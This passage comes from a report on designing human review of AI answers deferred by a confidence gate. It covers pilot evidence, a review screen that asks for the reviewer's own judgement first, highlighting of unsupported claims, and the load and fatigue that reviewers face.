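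One example concerned foraminal stenosis, a narrowing of the opening where a nerve leaves the spine. The report described narrowing and a compressed nerve root, which was the reason in favour, but it never named the condition at that level of the spine, which was the reason against. The model put the probability at 60%.

Every participant became more accurate after seeing the guidance, and whether people changed their answers depended on whether the model was right. On average, people with guidance were also more accurate than the model alone. But the pilot had no group that saw the guidance before answering, or that learned only that the model disagreed, so it can't show how much the order or the reasons contributed. The system also misses any mistake the person and the model share, because it moves on when they agree.

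### One deferred case on two screens

The Saudi data protection question shows how the order could matter. Suppose the gate deferred the model's answer because the cited article is about reporting breaches but contains no deadline.

If the screen starts with the full explanation, the reviewer sees the model's answer, its 95% confidence and its reason. The article is on the right subject, and the reviewer may remember that 72 hours is the correct deadline. Only the link between the article and the deadline is false, so the reviewer could easily approve the answer without opening the Law.

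The alternative starts with the reviewer's own judgement:

1. The screen shows the question, the Law and the regulations, with a note that the gate deferred the case.
2. The reviewer records an answer.
3. The screen shows the model's answer and highlights the claim that the article sets a 72-hour deadline, next to the text of the article.
4. The reviewer makes a final decision and records whether the highlighted claim was really unsupported.

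A reviewer who found the deadline in the regulations can now reject the model's answer quickly. A reviewer who made the same mistake as the model gets a second chance to notice it, because the highlight appears even when the reviewer and the model agree. If the gate's checker overlooked the deadline in the article, the reviewer can see that from the text beside the claim.

Some evidence supports the parts of this design. Bondi and colleagues' results support the note, and Jain and colleagues' results support showing the source. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which asking people to decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, recommends the same order and describes a study in which people delegated better when explanations made clear how human and model reasoning differed.

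Evidence on highlighting is less direct. *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts that supported a model's answer, which cut checking time by nearly 25%. People correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) flagged doubtful steps instead. Models answered more questions correctly after feedback on 10% of their steps, but the study used GPT-5.6 in place of a human inspector.

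None of these experiments showed people a flagged mismatch between confidence and explanation, so the advantage of the second screen is an inference. The flag is also a form of advice, so a reviewer might overturn a correct answer because of a false alarm. A team can test for both effects by randomly assigning deferred cases to the two screens, then counting the errors reviewers miss and the correct answers they change.

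### Review load and fatigue

Independent checking takes time. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, reviewing 200 cases would take about 3.4 hours with explanations and 8.4 hours with source passages. A team might therefore use source passages only where errors would have serious consequences.

Deferred cases may also take longer than average. In Jain and colleagues' study, people rated 25.2 sentences an hour across the full set and about 14 an hour on the low-confidence sentences. The difference may reflect extra reading as well as difficulty, because most people in the low-confidence groups also had AI material to read. A later round that included high-confidence sentences was also slow, averaging 13.0 ratings an hour.

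Collecting five ratings for a majority vote on each of the 280 deferred sentences would take about 95 hours at 14.8 ratings an hour, the rate in the follow-up with quotations. The resulting system got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each extra correct verdict would take roughly 1.4 hours of rating time.

Strong and colleagues expect deferral to reduce fatigue by leaving doctors with fewer cases, but their pilot didn't measure it. A shorter queue could still be tiring if every case in it is hard. Jain and colleagues analysed only the first 28 or 42 ratings from each person, so their accuracy figures don't show what happens over a long shift. Koch describes another possible effect, in which people's confidence in their own judgement rose to match an AI's and stayed high after the AI was gone. A reviewer who reads confident answers all day might therefore be more confident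 in their own judgement of the next case.

A team can check for both effects by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and comparing reviewers' accuracy early and late in a shift. These cases should be as hard as the deferred ones, since tired reviewers may still get easy cases right.
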